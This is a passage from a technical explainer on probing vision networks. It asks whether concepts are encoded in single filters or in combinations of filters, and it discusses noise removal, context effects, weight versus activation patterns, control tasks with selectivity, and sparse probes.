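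These figures assume independent units. Real units overlap, so the effect is somewhat smaller. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, which matters for large dictionaries of random directions. With fixed thresholds, the best of 10,000 useless candidates would score about 0.69.

Selecting the unit on too few images can also lower the single-unit score. Suppose one unit in the layer has a true accuracy of 0.60 and the other 255 are useless. On 100 images, the best useless unit will usually score higher than the right one, so the researcher will pick it. Its held-out score is then 0.50, which a combination easily beats. With 1,000 images, the best useless unit scores only about 0.54, and the researcher will nearly always pick the right one. A fair comparison therefore needs enough images for choosing the unit as well as for fitting the weights.

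### Gains that hold up on new images

The table gives five constructed cases in which a combination wins without fitting any noise. The concept appears in half of the images, the weights are ideal, and all noise has variance 1. The accuracies are for an unlimited supply of new images, so measuring them on a validation set would not lower them.

| Case | Units | Best unit | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
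| Noise removal | A = concept + noise, B = the same noise | 69% | 100% |
| Redundant copies | Nine units, each concept + its own noise | 69% | 93% |
| Context | An airplane unit and a sky unit | 80% | 87% |
| Union | Ten units, one for each breed of dog | 55% | 100% |
| True distribution | A = concept + noise, B = concept − the same noise | 69% | 100% |

### Noise removal

Suppose unit A responds to fur but also varies with the contrast of the photograph, while unit B responds only to contrast. Subtracting B from A cancels the contrast and leaves only the response to fur. B alone detects fur no better than chance, with 50% accuracy, but the combination detects it perfectly. The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which describes one brain imaging channel that records a brain signal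 plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat.

In a real layer, B would cancel the noise in A only partly. If B's activation has a correlation of 0.9 with that noise, the best combination reaches 87%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it reaches 72%. In both cases the combination would score higher than A alone.

The case for calling this encoding distributed comes from information theory. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, separate information that one neuron holds alone (unique), information that several neurons each hold (redundant), and information available only from several neurons together (synergistic). They compare synergy to an encrypted message and its key. For two units,

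I(y; A, B) − I(y; A) − I(y; B) = synergy − redundancy

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. In the fur example, the pair reveals the full 1 bit, A alone about 0.16 bits, and B alone none. B has nothing to share with A, so the remaining 0.84 bits are synergy. Most of what the layer holds about fur is in neither unit by itself.

B, on the other hand, behaves the same whether or not the picture contains fur. Without A, the layer holds no information about fur, while without B it still allows 69% accuracy. The case fits neither definition from the start of this comparison. The encoding is not strictly local, because A does not carry all of the layer's information about fur, but it is not distributed either, because B carries none of that information. The plainest description is that one unit encodes fur, but both are needed to read it well. Someone building a detector can reasonably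 care only about needing both units, but someone labeling units also has to know which one encodes fur.

### Redundant copies

The average of nine units that all respond to the concept, each with independent noise, detects the concept more accurately than one unit does because averaging reduces the noise. The noise in the average of m such units has a standard deviation of 1/√m, so the accuracy is Φ(√m/2), which is 69% for one unit, 84% for four and 93% for nine.

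The independence of the noise matters more than the number of copies. If every copy had the same noise, averaging nine units would still score 69%. If the noise in each pair of units had a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine would score only 75%. Near-duplicate filters in one layer process the same image and probably share much of their noise, so averaging them may help only a little.

Calling this encoding "distributed" is partly right, because no unit detects dogs well alone and each adds some accuracy. But all nine units carry the same signal, and removing any one would lower accuracy only from 93% to 92%. *Local encoding with spare copies* is a better name, and "dog unit" would be a fair label for each of the nine.

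Ehrlich and colleagues define *representational complexity* as the average number of neurons that one must observe together to obtain a piece of information. It is 1 when single neurons suffice for everything, as with exact copies, and equals the size of the layer when no information is available without observing every neuron. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, it fell during training and from one hidden layer to the next. The measure is hard to apply to a whole layer of a vision network because the number of information terms rises from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six. Larger layers therefore require sampling or grouping. The method also needs activations with only a few possible values, which they built into their networks.

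### Context

Airplane photographs tend to contain sky, so a sky unit helps to detect airplanes. Suppose an airplane unit fires on 90% of images with an airplane and 30% of the others, for an accuracy of 80%. A sky unit fires on 95% of the airplane images and 40% of the others. If the two units fire independently within each group, a combination that requires both to fire detects 85.5% of the airplanes and raises false alarms on 12% of the other images, for an accuracy of about 87%.

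This gain depends on the photographs. In a collection where half of the airplanes are in hangars and half of the other pictures show sky, the sky unit might fire on 50% of each group. The combination then fires on 45% of the airplanes and wrongly on 15% of the other pictures, so its accuracy falls to 65%, while the airplane unit's stays at 80%.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that real probes rely heavily on such features. After fitting a probe for each object, they collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the object. None of its training images contained the object, yet it detected the object in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the first probe. The weights of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where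 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. For comparison, the similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, was 0.44.

The 74% figure overstates the role of background, because the first probe selected the false alarms and training on them passes on much of what that probe had learned. For example, a cow that a horse probe mistakes for a horse also has legs, fur and a long head. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count any feature as spurious if it predicts the concept without being necessary for it, so features of the object's own body can count too.

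Two other results show more directly that the surroundings matter. Images generated to excite the probe for "car" contained road and vegetation, and the probe for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, where one would expect sky. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of test images with random ones, average accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The cutting and pasting may have caused some of that fall, since even their best probe reached only 61% on these images. That probe was trained on pixel masks and had one weight per channel, so both masks and pooling seem to reduce reliance on context.

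The gain from adding the sky unit shows that airplanes and sky occur together in the photographs, but the network need not have linked them. The unit responds to sky in the same way over an empty field. A defender of "distributed" could reply that the unit still holds statistical information about airplanes, and that the network may use it. Some concepts also include their surroundings, and it is hard to say what would remain of "airport" without runways and terminals. For an object such as an airplane, though, whether the network has linked it to sky depends on what the network does with the sky unit, which no probe score measures.

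### Union

A layer could have a separate, perfect unit for each of ten equally common breeds of dog. The poodle unit fires only on poodles, so it misses 90% of dogs, and if half the images show dogs, its accuracy for "dog" is 55%. Adding up the ten units gives 100%. The head and body filters described earlier shared a region because their thresholds were too high, but no threshold would make the poodle unit detect beagles.

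In one sense, "dog" is distributed here, since no unit stands for dogs in general. But one unit is enough to identify the dog in each picture, and that unit encodes its breed locally. With breed labels, the same layer would count as entirely local. The result therefore depends on the choice of labels, which is a concern for networks trained on ImageNet because 117 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

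It would help to know whether the network itself adds the breeds together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues pushed ResNet50's activations slightly along the direction of a "dog" probe, and the outputs for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most other classes. A general dog feature would explain this, but so would a direction that collects many breed units, because pushing along it raises every breed's unit at once. A simpler check is to score each unit on each breed separately. If the units with large weights for "dog" each detect one breed almost perfectly, the combination is a union of breed detectors.

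### True distribution

In the last case, A is the concept plus noise and B is the concept minus the same noise. Each unit responds to the concept and has an accuracy of 69% alone. Their sum is twice the concept, so the pair has an accuracy of 100%. This fits the definition of a distributed encoding exactly.

The only serious objection is the earlier one about axes. The concept is half the sum of A and B, so a rotation would put it on a single axis. That makes the encoding simple, but not local to a unit, because the network's own units are A and B.

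The scores for a truly distributed concept are identical to those for noise removal, 69% and 100%, although two units respond to the concept in the first case and only one in the second. Representational complexity hardly separates the cases either, at about 1.84 for noise removal and between 1.68 and 1.84 for the distributed concept, depending on the definition of redundancy. Removing a unit, by holding it at its average value and refitting the probe, does separate them. Accuracy for the distributed concept falls to 69% whichever unit is removed. With noise removal, it falls to 69% without B but to 50% without A.

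### Why weights do not locate a concept

A probe can give a large weight to a unit that carries no information about the concept, so looking at its weights can't replace such tests. In the noise-removal case, the best weights are 1 for A and −1 for B, which makes the two units look equally important. Haufe and colleagues also construct a case in which the two classes differ only in channel 1, but the best weights give channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2, and 0.92 for the weighted combination. According to them, non-zero weights on two channels show only that the signal is in at least one of them.

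Their remedy is to convert the weights into an *activation pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a probe whose weighted sum is s, the entry for unit j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s) / Var(s)

where xⱼ is the unit's activation. In the noise-removal case, s = A − B, which equals the concept. A rises by 1 when the concept appears and B does not change, so the pattern is (1, 0). For the truly distributed concept, the pattern is (1, 1). Two cases with the same scores therefore have different patterns, and the patterns point to the right units.

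Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, a known signal and a strong distracting source. The weights from three versions of a linear classifier correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 to 0.76 before conversion and 0.96 to 0.99 after it. All three versions put large weights on an area that contained only the distracting source. Forcing most weights to zero did not solve the problem, because a probe with few non-zero weights can read a signal that is present in many channels.

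*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same divergence in vision networks. Pahde and colleagues added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and obtained each concept's true direction by comparing each image's activations with and without it. They then compared the weights of a linear classifier with a simple pattern, the difference between the average activations of images with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction, but the classifier separated the images better. The classifier's highest-weighted units often responded to unrelated features. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present, the task that a concept score measures.

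Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the pattern an encoding direction and the weights a decoding direction. The two coincide when the noise is at right angles to the encoding direction, as it is for the truly distributed concept, which moves both units up while the noise moves them in opposite directions. In the noise-removal case, the concept moves only A but the noise moves both units, so the best decoding direction must differ from the encoding direction to cancel the noise.

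How often that happens depends on how a network arranges its concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied what a network needs for a linear probe trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. For yes-or-no concepts and standard training, they proved that, under certain conditions, each concept must add its own direction at right angles to the others. They found this structure partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image networks. The more fully this structure holds, the less one concept disturbs the reading of another, and the closer weights should be to patterns. It does not favor single units, because directions at right angles can each run across many units.

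A probe's weights can be misleading even when one unit classifies every image correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing hyperplane to the nearest training example. Suppose a dog unit has activations of 1 or 3 for dogs and −1 or −3 for everything else, so a threshold at zero is always right, with a margin of 1. A grass unit is at 1 for the dogs with an activation of 1, at −1 for the non-dogs at −1, and at 0 for all other images. Weighting both units equally increases the margin to √2, or about 1.41, so the classifier does this even though accuracy doesn't improve. Kumar and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier will use other features whenever they separate the examples nearest the boundary. A probe trained with logistic loss on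 separable data moves towards the maximum-margin solution if training continues long enough. They worked with text, but the proof applies to any numerical vectors, including pooled image activations.

Patterns do not solve the problem of context. In the airplane example, the sky unit fires on 95% of airplane images and 40% of the others, a difference of 55 percentage points, compared with 60 for the airplane unit. Both units therefore have large entries in the simple pattern of average differences. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried such patterns on their 148 objects, accuracy fell from 80% on ordinary images to 54% on random backgrounds, so patterns were no more robust than classifier weights. Haufe and colleagues point out that no analysis of this kind can separate two signals that always occur together. Separating airplanes from sky requires photographs of each without the other.

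## Control tasks and probe selectivity for image concepts

Testing a probe on held-out images can show that it has memorised individual training images, but not that it has memorised kinds of images, because knowing the kinds also helps it classify new images. For example, if a layer makes it easy to tell tigers, sparrows and kettles apart, a probe for "animal" can learn, class by class, that tigers and sparrows count and kettles don't. It will then classify new photographs of all three correctly, even if nothing in the layer is common to animals in general.

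A *control task* measures how well a probe can score by this sort of memorising. It has the same form as the real task, but its labels are random. The idea comes from language research, where the recurring kinds are words. Several recent vision studies use a form of it that cannot detect such memorising.

### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a language network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe could score well by memorising that "kitchen" is a noun, for example, without detecting any grammatical information in ELMo.

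To measure this, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn according to the real tag frequencies, and used it for every occurrence of that word in both the training and evaluation text. For example, if "kitchen" was assigned "adverb", it was tagged as an adverb everywhere. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to identify each word and recall its tag, and it can only guess for words that were absent from training.

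*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default (1,000 hidden values) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
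| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden values | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 point on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The 0.1-point gain is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a way that a linear probe cannot read. Linear probes also memorise a good deal, since this one got 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right.

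Narrowing the probe raised selectivity with little loss on the real task. With 10 hidden values instead of 1,000, the hidden-layer probe lost 0.1 point on the real task and 12.2 on the control. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 narrows it in the same way, by first compressing the activations to 10 numbers. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, as did the right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Dropout, which sets random inputs and hidden values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it was unreliable, raising the linear probe's selectivity and slightly lowering the hidden-layer probe's. Stopping training early made little difference on this task.

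A linear probe for one yes-or-no concept already reduces the filter activations to a single number, so its rank can't be lowered further. Weight decay and smaller training sets still apply, and a researcher can also limit how many filters the probe uses.

### One random label per photograph

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) is more explicit, specifying that each distinct word gets one random tag, which is then used for every occurrence of that word. A vision researcher who follows the shorter definition will probably label each photograph at random. Since photographs do not recur as words do, the control then measures nothing about the probe.

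The coin flip that labels a held-out photograph is independent of the image and of the coin flips for the training photographs. Any probe will therefore be right half the time on average, whether it is one filter with a threshold, 512 weighted filters or a large network. Every probe's selectivity is then its accuracy on the real concept minus 50%, so the gap between the single filter and the combination stays the same.

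Three recent vision studies ran controls of this kind. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) probed image transformers of three sizes. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) and *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) probed models that answer questions about images.

| Study | Real task | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Even guessing |
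|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna Kumar | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Up to 85.5% | 0.02–0.20% | 0.1% |
| Hong and Quan | Photograph or blank image | At least 99% in the best layer | 47.8–48.6%, averaged over layers | 50% |
| Chandhok and colleagues | 15 PASCAL classes | 94.1–97.3% | 10.4–15.5% | 6.7% |

Accuracy on the PASCAL control tasks is somewhat higher than uniform guessing would give, perhaps because the classes differ in size and a probe can favour the common ones. The other control accuracies are what any probe would get.

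Such controls still catch some mistakes. The control will score above chance if a researcher chooses filters or thresholds on the test images, like the useless unit that scored 64% on the images used to pick it, or if test images and their labels get into the training set. Hong and Quan used their control to answer the objection that a probe could separate any two sets of activations. It does so for random halves of one set of photographs, but two sets that differ consistently, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, may be just as easy to separate as photographs and blanks.

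Krishna Kumar's shuffled-label control can't support the further conclusion that the probes do not exploit spurious correlations. Shuffling breaks the link between the label "airplane" and sky as thoroughly as the link between the label and airplanes, so control accuracy would be at chance even if the real probe relied only on sky.

A control can also mislead when its label frequencies differ from those of the real task. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) probed a vision-language model for its answers to 191 multiple-choice questions. For the control, it assigned each question a random letter from A to D with equal probability. In the real answer key, A and B are roughly three times as common as C and D, so a probe that always answers A scores 37% on the real task and about 25% on the control. That probe would have a selectivity of 12 points without reading anything from the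 model. The paper reports selectivity without the control accuracies, and its figures are hard to reconcile with controls near 25%. One probe scored 41.9% at a point in the model where the paper puts selectivity below 10. A control should keep the real label frequencies, as Hewitt and Liang's did, and a report should give both accuracies.

### Random labels for classes, and the corrected gap

A useful control for images needs kinds of images that recur, such as object classes or scene types. The researcher draws one random label for each kind and gives it to all images of that kind, in both the training set and the held-out set.

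In this example, a dataset has 100 classes with equal numbers of images, and 40 of the classes are animals. The real task is to tell whether an image shows an animal. For the control task, the researcher draws 40 classes at random, which might include tigers, kettles and violins, and labels their images positive. For each task, the researcher chooses the best unit, sets its threshold and fits the combination's weights from scratch on the training images, using the same weight penalty in both. Balanced accuracy is a better measure than plain accuracy because 60% of the images are negative. It averages accuracy on the positive images and accuracy on the negative ones, so guessing gives 50%. The figures below are invented.

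| | Best unit | Combination | Combination minus unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 78 | 95 | 17 |
| Random 40 classes | 62 | 74 | 12 |
| Selectivity | 16 | 21 | 5 |

The *corrected gap* is the combination's advantage on the real task minus its advantage on the control:

(95 − 78) − (74 − 62) = 5

The combination beats the unit by 17 points on animals, but its extra weights add 12 points on an arbitrary set of 40 classes. Only the remaining 5 points are specific to animals, and they equal the combination's selectivity minus the unit's.

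The unit scores above 50% on the control because the researcher picks it from many. If each of 512 units fires on a random half of the classes, the one that best matches the 40 randomly chosen classes will have a balanced accuracy of about 66%. When every image had its own random label, the chosen unit scored only 50% on new images. When the random labels are assigned by class, it keeps its score because the new images come from the same classes. The control therefore accounts for the choice of unit as well as the fitting of weights.

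One random draw is not enough for the control. A random group of 40 classes contains 16 animal classes on average, but about one draw in thirty contains 21 or more, and the control then partly repeats the real task. A hundred draws give a stable average to subtract. They also show how unusual the real gap is. If only two of the hundred random groups have a gap as large as the one for animals, the gap is unlikely to be due to luck in the grouping.

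The corrected gap can be negative, as in Hewitt and Liang's second task, which was to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. In the control, each distinct word was randomly assigned to point to itself, to the first word or to the last, and kept that assignment wherever it occurred. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%. The more flexible probe gained 3.3 points on the real task and 10.6 on the control, for a corrected gap of −7.3. Hewitt and Liang still concluded that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract, because even hidden-layer probes tuned for selectivity stayed ahead on the real task. A negative corrected gap means only that flexibility could account for the whole advantage.

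No published study seems to apply class-level controls to both single filters and filter combinations. Nobody knows yet how much of the advantage of combinations in experiments such as Net2Vec would remain under those controls.

The correction works best on the union case, where a layer has a separate unit for each class. Adding up the 40 animal units detects animals perfectly, but adding up the units for any other 40 classes detects that group equally well, so the corrected gap is zero. The correction would not remove misleading gains from noise removal, redundant copies or context. For example, animals tend to appear on grass and among trees, while a control group that mixes tigers with kettles and violins has no shared setting, so a combination that responds to the background gains more on the real task than on the control.

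### Choosing the classes

A random set of classes doesn't work as a control when the concept is a single class. The control would also be a single class, such as "kettle", which is as real a concept as "dog" and might have its own unit. The researcher then needs finer classes, such as ImageNet's dog breeds, so that the control for "dog" can be a random set of as many ImageNet classes as there are breeds.

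For pixel labels, the researcher can pick a random set of object classes and mark all their pixels as positive. IoU depends heavily on how much of the image a concept covers, so the random set should cover about the same area as the real concept.

If a dataset has no suitable classes, clusters of similar images can replace them. The clusters should come from another network or from information such as captions. If they come from the layer under test, each one is by construction a region defined by several units together, which makes the control task too easy for a filter combination.

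The number of classes matters as much as the number of images. If the images of each class lie close together in a layer, a probe only has to put each class on the correct side of its boundary. By Cover's count, a probe with 512 weights and a bias can do this for every labeling of 100 class averages in general position. A threshold on one unit can produce at most 200 of these labelings, so the 512 single units can produce at most about 100,000 between them, while there are more than 10^28 ways to choose 40 of the 100 classes. With so few classes, the combination may score close to 100% on the control. Even if it is also perfect on the real task, the corrected gap is then only the unit's control score minus its real score, which is nearly always negative. With 1,000 classes and AlexNet's 256 filters, the control is more informative because a probe can produce only a minute fraction of all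 labelings.

### Shuffling within groups

Some concepts vary within a class. One chair is wooden and another metal, so a control that gives all chairs the same label is unlike the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, has a design that suits such cases. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model (patching) would succeed. Patching succeeded more often at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could score well from position alone.

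One control gave all states at a position the same random label, like the class-level control above. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved each position's exact success rate but left nothing else in the labels predictable. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they used more than position.

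With images, this design can test whether a probe relies on context. To test a probe for airplanes, a researcher could group the photographs by scene, such as runway, hangar and open sky, and shuffle the labels "airplane" and "no airplane" within each scene. A probe that uses only the scene will score about the same on real and shuffled labels. If the combination's lead over the best unit is as large on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, scene information is enough to explain that lead. The design needs photographs with and without the object in most scenes, and it cannot work for "animal" when photographs are grouped by class, because all tigers have the same label.

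### Accuracy on shuffled training labels

Random labels for single photographs are informative if the researcher measures accuracy on the training images, because that accuracy shows how many arbitrary labels a probe can store. In the earlier calculation for 100 images and 256 useless units, the best unit reached about 68%, while a combination of all 256 can reach 100%. This 32-point difference is a fair comparison for a gap between training scores on real labels. It isn't direct evidence about a gap between held-out scores, and subtracting it from that gap would mix two different quantities.

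Training accuracy on random labels depends on the layer as well as on the probe. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet training image one of 100,000 random labels and trained a linear probe to predict them from an image transformer's activations. The probe got about 70% of the random labels right after the transformer had trained on the same images with their correct classes, but failed when the transformer had its initial random weights. In the trained transformer, the probe's accuracy rose with depth from close to 0% at the first layer.

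Becker and colleagues use this accuracy to measure how much the network has memorised about individual images. For probe comparisons, this means that a control result from one layer does not apply to another, and that images from the network's own training set may be easier to memorise than new ones.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. For them, probing is a way to estimate the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R. Any probe gives a lower limit:

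I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels before anyone looks at the activations, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average cross-entropy loss over the true distribution of examples. A smaller loss brings the limit closer to the true value. Restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse, so a researcher should use the most accurate probe available. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the representation encoding it.

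They also object to the control task itself. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for it. The best possible solution to the control is a look-up table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. The control also removes the ambiguity of real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in a sentence but has only one tag in the control.

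Pimentel and colleagues are right about part of this question. A test of whether one unit carries all the layer's information about a concept should use the best possible probe for both the single unit and the combination. Suppose a unit is silent for most images, fires moderately for dogs and fires strongly for cats. A single threshold low enough to include the dogs will also include the cats, but two thresholds pick out the dogs perfectly. A combination could then beat the unit with a single threshold even though the unit holds all the information.

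Information alone cannot settle the comparison between single filters and filter combinations. All the units together always hold at least as much information as one of them, just as the best combination always fits the training data at least as well as the best unit. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the activations for a sentence contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does. By the same argument, a layer of a vision network contains no more information about dogs than the photograph. The network puts the information in a form that is easier to read, and the number of units needed to read a concept is part of that ease. Pimentel and colleagues accept that "ease of extraction" is worth studying, and that simple probes may reveal how a representation organises its information, but they do not offer a measure of ease of extraction.

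Small datasets also make estimates of information less accurate. In theory, the language model BERT cannot hold less information about a word's tag than fastText, which represents each word without its context. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, yet for Turkish their probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. They attribute this to the limited training data. A filter combination may score below a single filter for the same reason.

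### When the control subtracts real information

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a network cannot have learned random labels, so any success on the control task must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on the language model GPT-2. If this reasoning were right, replacing the trained weights with random ones should not affect control accuracy. They tried a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a prompting method that trains a short prefix to make the model itself output the tag.

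| Method | Trained: real task | Trained: control | Random weights: real task | Random weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the probe with hidden layers and 67 for prompting. The methods also rank differently by selectivity than by how much they learn from a model with random weights. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, but learns by far the least from the random model.

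Hewitt and Liang found the opposite. Their linear probe's control accuracy was higher on an untrained network (75.7%) than on ELMo's first layer (71.2%) or second layer (65.2%). This is probably because their untrained network took ELMo's trained word representations as input, so the probe could still easily identify each word, whereas Li and colleagues reset the whole model. In both cases, control accuracy seems to depend on how easily a probe can identify each word. The counterpart for images is how easily it can identify the class.

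The corrected gap can subtract class identity, which is real information that the network has learned. The table shows three idealised layers for the 100 classes, with perfect combinations and no noise. The control scores are averages over many draws.

| Layer | Unit, "animal" | Combination, "animal" | Unit, control | Combination, control | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 51 | 100 | 51 | 100 | 0 |
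| One unit per class, plus an animal unit | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 | −46 |
| Each class a random pattern over 512 units | 66 | 100 | 66 | 100 | 0 |

The first layer has a unit for every class, while the third spreads each class over hundreds of units. The corrected gap is zero for both because neither layer represents animals as a group, so "animal" is no easier to decode than a random set of 40 classes. Yet "animal" is distributed in the third layer, since many units each carry a little information about it.

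So the corrected gap tests something narrower than the raw gap does. It can show whether a combination gains from something that animals share, but not whether the encoding of each class is local or distributed. A researcher can test that by comparing the best unit with the combination on each class separately. In the first layer, single units will match the combination on every class, but in the third they will fall far short.

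Holding out whole classes avoids the subtraction. The researcher could fit the unit and the combination on 30 of the animal classes and 45 of the others, then test both on the remaining 25 classes. Memorising the training classes doesn't help a probe classify new ones. In the layer with one unit per class, the units for the ten unseen animals never fired during training, so they received no weight, and the combination falls to 50%. If the combination still beats the best unit on unseen classes, it must be using something the training and test animals share. That could still be grass, or a resemblance between training tigers and test leopards, so the held-out classes should include animals unlike those in training and photographs in unusual settings.

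## Limiting the number of filters a probe may use

Experiments such as Net2Vec report two main scores for a concept, one for a single filter and one for the whole layer. A *k-sparse probe*, which is a linear probe with non-zero weights on at most k filters, covers the range in between. In AlexNet's conv5, k = 1 is a single filter with a threshold and k = 256 is the full combination. Plotting the held-out score of the best probe for each k shows how many filters it takes to detect the concept, not only whether more than one helps.

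A small k also limits the probe's capacity. By Cover's count, a probe on three given filters and a bias can produce at most 323,600 labelings of 100 images. There are 2,763,520 ways to choose three filters out of 256, so all 3-sparse probes together can produce at most about 9 × 10^11 of the more than 10^30 possible labelings. A perfect training score on 100 images is therefore informative at k = 3, unlike at k = 256.

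### Searching for the best k filters

Finding the best k filters is hard. A computer can try all 32,640 pairs of filters in conv5, but there are 8.8 billion sets of five and about 3 × 10^17 sets of ten. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast method that is always right. Researchers use approximations, which differ most in how they treat correlated filters.

The simplest selection method is the difference in class means. It scores each filter by how much its average activation differs between images with and without the concept, then keeps the top k. Since it scores filters one at a time, it can pick duplicates that add no information. In the earlier example, a fur filter and a strap filter together detect dogs. Suppose the layer has two identical fur filters, and the strap filter misses one dog in ten. Each fur filter has a mean difference of 0.67 and the strap filter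 has 0.57, so at k = 2 the method picks both fur filters and the IoU stays at 0.5, while one fur filter and the strap filter together would reach 0.9.

Ranking filters by their mutual information with the label has the same weakness. It can also give a high rank to filters that a linear probe cannot use well, such as one that fires moderately for dogs and strongly for cats. Neither method finds a filter that only cancels noise. In the noise-removal case, filter B ranks last on both measures, although adding it to filter A raises accuracy from 69% to 100%.

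A dense probe, which puts weight on every filter, does find B, because it gives B a large negative weight. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked the neurons of translation and language models by their probe weights, much as the 2014 and 2018 vision studies ranked filters. But duplicates can all rank low, because the probe may split the weight between them.

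An L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The researcher minimises

Loss(w, b) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where a larger λ leaves fewer non-zero weights. If two filters are identical, the probe's output depends only on the sum of their weights. To reach a sum of 2, the probe can use weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, and the penalty is 2λ each time. Nothing in the formula favours one of these solutions, so the result depends on the fitting software. With near-duplicates, small accidents of the training images decide, and another sample of images might give all the weight to the other filter. Scale matters too. If one of the two has activations 10% larger, it needs less weight for the same effect and takes everything, so the researcher should first rescale all filters to equal variance.

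This makes L1 reasonable for counting filters but unreliable for identifying them. A penalty on squared weights spreads the weight equally across duplicate filters, because weights of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, while weights of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 4. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties in an *elastic net* so that their probe would keep groups of correlated neurons.

Repeated pruning starts from a dense probe, drops the filters with the smallest weights, refits the rest and repeats. When it drops one of two duplicate filters, the refit shifts the dropped filter's weight to the other. It can still lose every copy of a filter if it drops them all in the same round, so removing only a few filters at a time is safer.

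Greedy search works in the other direction, starting with the best single filter and repeatedly adding the one that helps most alongside those already chosen. It finds the noise-cancelling filter and skips exact duplicates, which add nothing. It can miss the best pair when that pair doesn't include the best single filter. If filter C has an accuracy of 75% alone, greedy search starts with C and does not find A and B together until k = 3. Reaching k = 10 in a layer of 256 filters requires 2,515 fits, which takes little compute for probes this size.

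Exact search proves that no other set of k filters fits the training data better than the one it finds. For a layer of 256 filters, this only requires trying every pair at k = 2, and trying every triple is feasible if each fit is fast. If two filters are exact duplicates, the search still has to choose between them arbitrarily.

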